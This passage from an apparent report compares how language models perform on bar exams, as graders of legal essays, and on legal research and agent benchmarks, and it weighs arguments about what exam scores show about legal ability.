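Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. The Polish results show that a model's marks can be badly wrong. GPT-4o gave all three judgments 28 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while the committee gave them zero. It also ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's.

The Thai results are more encouraging. The three examiners and 26 models each marked the same 15 answers, using the official grading rules and a reference answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models. On two of the three questions, it was 0.75 both among the examiners and among the models.

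The gap came from the question about company directors. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The grading rules don't cover such an omission. Most of the models marked like the two more generous examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one.

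Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the majority view and miss a legitimate minority view. The concern is reasonable, but their evidence is three answers and one strict examiner. The examiners' disagreement is at least as important. A difference of five or six points on one question could easily decide whether someone passes a 30-point exam. In the Japanese study, each answer had a single marker, so one unusually strict expert could have lowered all the scores in a subject.

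The Thai markers may have done better than GPT-4o did in Poland because they were newer, or because short answers are easier than full judgments to check against a model answer. Eight of the 26 markers had also taken the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest of these, with 8 out of 30, yet its marking agreed most closely with the majority. A model's ability to apply an answer key may not depend much on its ability to write an answer.

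### Do written answers lag behind multiple choice?

Models up to 2025 probably did worse on written legal work than on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 got 74% on the Polish multiple-choice test but failed the written judgment, and Bielik's gap was much larger. Karp and colleagues describe similar results from Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but produced incomplete or incoherent documents in the drafting stage. GPT-4's essays on the US bar exam also ranked well below its multiple-choice answers, even though the essay marks may have been generous.

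Martínez argues in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) that this gap matters because essays are closer than multiple-choice questions to lawyers' daily work. He expects AI to help with research if lawyers check the citations, but is less sure that it will draft documents or advise clients well.

It is harder to tell whether the best models of 2026 still have this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 got 67% of the marks on the Thai essays, far below leading models' accuracy on the LSAT, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the best of the 42 human candidates got only 70% on the essays. Ranks are a fairer comparison. Claude and Gemini were close to the top of the human group, but a group of 42 is too small to show whether they would be in the top 5% or top 0.1% of all candidates.

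GPT-5.4 Pro's result is some evidence that a gap remains. It scored 16, a narrow pass, and 15 of the 42 human candidates also passed. The older GPT-5 scored 180 on the LSAT, which about one in 670 human scores reaches. This evidence is weak because the two exams differ in language, country and subject. A better study would give current models both halves of the same bar exam and have trained examiners mark the essays blind, alongside essays by real candidates.

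### Legal tasks outside exams

Even an essay question is simpler than most legal work, because it supplies all the relevant facts and takes only an hour or so to answer. Tests of more realistic tasks have had very uneven results.

Models already do some routine legal tasks well. Karp and colleagues had models check the formal requirements in 101 cases, such as whether the right person had filed the appeal and how much the fee was. GPT-4.1 was right about 98% of the time. Checking whether an appeal was on time was easy because only 4% were late, so a program that always answered "on time" would be right about 96% of the time on that item. GPT-4.1 also did well on harder items, although it failed to write an acceptable judgment.

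Language models have been less reliable at legal research. Karp and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that commercial tools that search legal databases before answering gave false or unsupported information in 17–33% of cases. Some of the tools' makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

Chen and colleagues compared many models on two kinds of legal test in 2026. One was LegalBench, which mostly uses questions with short, fixed answers. The other was a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, which tests models as agents that carry out a task over many steps. Some of the scores were:

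| Model | LegalBench | Harvey's agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.1% | 34.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Snowdon 1.0 Large | 82.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 78.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.8% | 83.1% |

Gemma, a small model from Google, did slightly better than Claude on LegalBench and more than 50 points worse on the agent benchmark. Across the ten large models in the paper's main comparison, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.3, which is not clearly different from zero with so few models. The ten LegalBench scores also fall in a narrow range, between 76.8% and 84.3%. A group that included much weaker models would probably show a positive correlation.

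Researchers made Snowdon by training Qwen3.5 further to change its values. Its LegalBench score is four points higher than Qwen3.5's, and its agent score is 14 points lower. A person who gained four points on one legal test would not usually drop sharply on another.

These figures come from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and helped build Snowdon, so its rankings deserve some caution. A low agent score may also partly reflect how well a model works with the test software. But the differences are so large that a score on short legal questions is a poor guide to which of several good models will do best at longer tasks.

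### What passing the bar exam is worth

Katz and colleagues saw GPT-4's passing score on the bar exam as evidence that such models could make lawyers more productive. Katz said the technology could be a "force multiplier" that brings legal services to people who can't afford them, and he urged lawyers to learn to use the new tools.

This argument treats the exam as a minimum standard, so it doesn't require a model to have all the skills of a lawyer who passes. A model that confuses the basic rules of contract law is unlikely to be much help with contracts. Passing shows that a model knows enough law to be worth trying. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on the same questions was therefore useful information for anyone thinking of building a legal tool.

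Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparing professionals with bots is the wrong place to start. On AI Snake Oil, they point out that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble real legal tasks. People can also look things up at work, but not in an exam. They recommend testing models on the tasks that professionals do and studying professionals who use AI in their jobs, instead of collecting more exam scores.

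The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Katz's case is strongest for legal knowledge and Narayanan and Kapoor's is strongest for everything else a lawyer needs. The press release about GPT-4's result went further than the idea of a floor. It said the result proved that AI could perform complex legal tasks as well as humans or better, which a bar exam score can't support. The Polish models answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly but still invented provisions when they had to write a judgment. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's subtitle goes too far in calling human benchmarks "meaningless for bots". Failing a test of basic legal rules shows a weakness in a model, even if passing would not have shown that it could do a lawyer's job.

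Researchers can also test Katz's prediction about productivity. They could give lawyers realistic tasks, let a random half of the lawyers use a model, and have experts mark the work without knowing who had help. The study would need to count serious errors as well as time saved, because a lawyer who works twice as fast but misses an invented precedent may leave the client worse off.
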